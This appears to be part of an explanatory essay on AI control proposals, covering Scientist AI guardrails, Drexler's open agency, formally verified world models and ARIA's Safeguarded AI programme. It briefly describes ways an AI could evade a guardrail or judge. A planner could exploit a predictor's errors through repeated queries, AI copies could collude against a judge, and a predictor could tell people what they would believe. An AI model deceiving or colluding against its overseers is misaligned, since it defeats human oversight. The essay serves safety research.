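People could build a separate system that only predicts, instead of extracting predictions from the planner. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have a world model that generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks a more agentic AI's actions before that AI carries them out.

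The system should keep several theories, not just the most likely one. In the house example, suppose the temperature records make a heat-loss rate of 10% nine times as likely as a rate of 20%. Heating for the last two hours brings the house to 20.1 °C under the likelier theory, but only 14.2 °C under the other. A predictor that used only the likelier theory would approve the plan, while one that used both would report a 10% chance of a cold house and let the owner decide whether that is too much.

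Theories about causes would also avoid the mistake of the forecaster who blamed rate rises for inflation. A theory in which the central bank raises rates when it expects inflation explains the same records and predicts that a rate rise will lower inflation.

But a separate predictor may still learn to give the answers people would believe. Scientist AI is supposed to explain its observations, so if its data contains a false statement, it should explain why somebody wrote it. Nobody has shown that training can achieve this for questions that people can't check.

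Even an honest predictor can easily be turned into a planner. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good plans for any well-defined goal. Anyone with a copy could add a search procedure and a way to score outcomes, so people would have to protect the predictor from misuse as well as prevent goals from emerging inside it.

The planner can also exploit the predictor's mistakes if it can submit unlimited plans, as the attacking Go program exploited KataGo's. A judge would do better to hide the guardrail's answers from the planner and limit the number of attempts.

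### Separate proposers and critics

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, would divide the work further, in what he calls an open agency. Some AI models propose many different plans, and people discard most of them. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with a budget and a schedule. Drexler compares this to building a factory or developing a drug, where nobody would give planning, management and auditing to one person whose work nobody else could see. Any of the roles could go to an extremely capable model.

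The plans have to be readable because other systems must carry them out. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, Drexler's follow-up, argues that the process of producing them doesn't have to be readable. Models may exchange messages that people can't follow while they design and test a proposal, as long as the proposal comes with an explanation that survives criticism.

Dividing the work gives the judge second opinions, but copies of one language model would share many errors and might also collude against the judge. David Dalrymple (davidad), a programmer and mathematician, is convinced by Drexler's arguments that large groups of varied models can make such collusion very unlikely. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that two superhuman AIs in a debate would probably collude.

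Even ten critics can't replace a drug trial if nobody understands how the protein affects the disease.

### Proving that a plan is safe

People could write down the world model and have a computer prove that a plan is safe within it, instead of relying on an AI's answers. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) proposes doing this for the whole world, or enough of it to prevent an AI catastrophe. AI systems would help scientists write a formal model, which people would review as programmers review code. People would also agree on which outcomes to avoid. Another AI would then search for a plan, and a checker would have to prove that the plan avoids those outcomes in the model.

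The proposal assumes that people can understand a model accurate enough for the purpose, express the dangers as measurable features of it, and make the proofs practical. davidad found the first assumption much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from a trained planner. He also expected people to discover any false assumption before using the system, so the project would fail without causing a disaster.

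*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general approach with three parts. A world model describes what the AI's actions lead to, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can interpret are near the bottom, Bengio's approach is in the middle, and models that experts have fully audited, or have proved consistent with the laws of physics, are higher.

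For the house, a safety specification might be that the temperature never falls below 5 °C, so that the pipes don't freeze. Suppose the owner knows only that the house loses at most half its warmth in an hour. Under the plan that heats in the last four hours, the house starts at 20 °C, so it can't be colder than 10 °C after one hour or 5 °C after two. From then on, the heater adds 5 degrees every hour, so the temperature can't fall below 5 °C. The plan is therefore safe for every heat-loss rate up to 50%.

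The same vague model is useless for planning the owner's comfort, because it allows any final temperature between 9.7 and 40 °C. A guarantee can therefore need much less knowledge than a good plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue when they write that the model doesn't have to be complete.

But the proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the heater breaks down, a house that loses 25% of its warmth an hour will be at 3.6 °C after six hours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for ten steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe in the real world. For 100 steps, that minimum falls to 37%.

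### Does the model contain the original problem?

The main objection to all these proposals is that a predictor that is as capable as the planner and readable by people still poses most of the original problem. davidad expects Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to raise a version of this objection. Soares doubts that dividing a powerful AI into parts helps, because he thinks one part will end up with the dangerous capability.

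davidad replies that this part would be the one that searches for plans, and that the proofs would keep it under control. He expects the world model to consist mostly of science that people already have. The superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which means finding new designs that work according to known science. Another participant in the discussion disagrees and thinks that the AI will gain much of its new understanding while building the model.

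The same question of whether search or prediction is the hard part arises for the most powerful plans. If davidad is right, people can write the model, and an AI's advantage will be mainly in search. If the plans depend on science that people don't have, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, people would have to learn that science before they could audit the model. Judging by the drug industry, much useful knowledge is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

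They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose describing what people might do as a set of possibilities and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. A central bank, for example, could ask for a plan that does no great harm whether or not the public believes its promises. It is hard to choose a set wide enough to contain what really happens but narrow enough that some useful plan passes. A commenter who summarised davidad's proposal thinks that much of the work is finding such a set, and that it should be possible to show this first in a toy example.

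Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world isn't too complex to model, at least in the cases that matter, because an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world that someone can model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this by showing that any agent that can reliably reach a wide range of distant goals must contain a model of its environment. But people might not be able to read that model, and an AI with one good plan for doing harm doesn't need the wide competence that the theorem assumes.

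The more convincing reply is that a model can cover just one narrow domain. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Even there, the specification has to be accurate, because a capable planner will find any gap between what people wrote and what they meant. A proof about a DNA synthesizer also doesn't rule out other kinds of catastrophe.

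### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with davidad as its first director. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build international agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees.

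General AI models then improved faster than davidad had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains why the programme stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the task. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, reports in the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that work went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

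ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, by September 2026 some of the theoretical projects had finished, others were still running, and teams could still apply for money to build and verify security-critical software. The programme ends in late 2027.

Software is a good place to start because its rules are mostly known. In an earlier American programme, software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even on a helicopter with people on board. For a power grid, engineers also have to model the weather, the equipment and the customers.

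The programme's tools rely on proofs that are much easier to check than to find, as Christiano would hope. One kind is a Lyapunov function, a number that falls at every step until a system reaches its target. For a heating controller, it could be the squared distance from 20 °C. A judge who can confirm that the controller always shrinks this number doesn't have to follow every possible future temperature. An AI can find a suitable function, and a small program that people trust can check it.

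As AI does more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, the part Ammann thinks needs careful auditing. The programme also plans to compare the model with measurements while a system is running, and some systems would have a backup controller. In the house example, a reading of 8 °C after the first hour would show that the assumed limit on heat loss was wrong. If a backup controller then switched on the heater, the house would be at 8.2 °C after the second hour instead of 3.2 °C.
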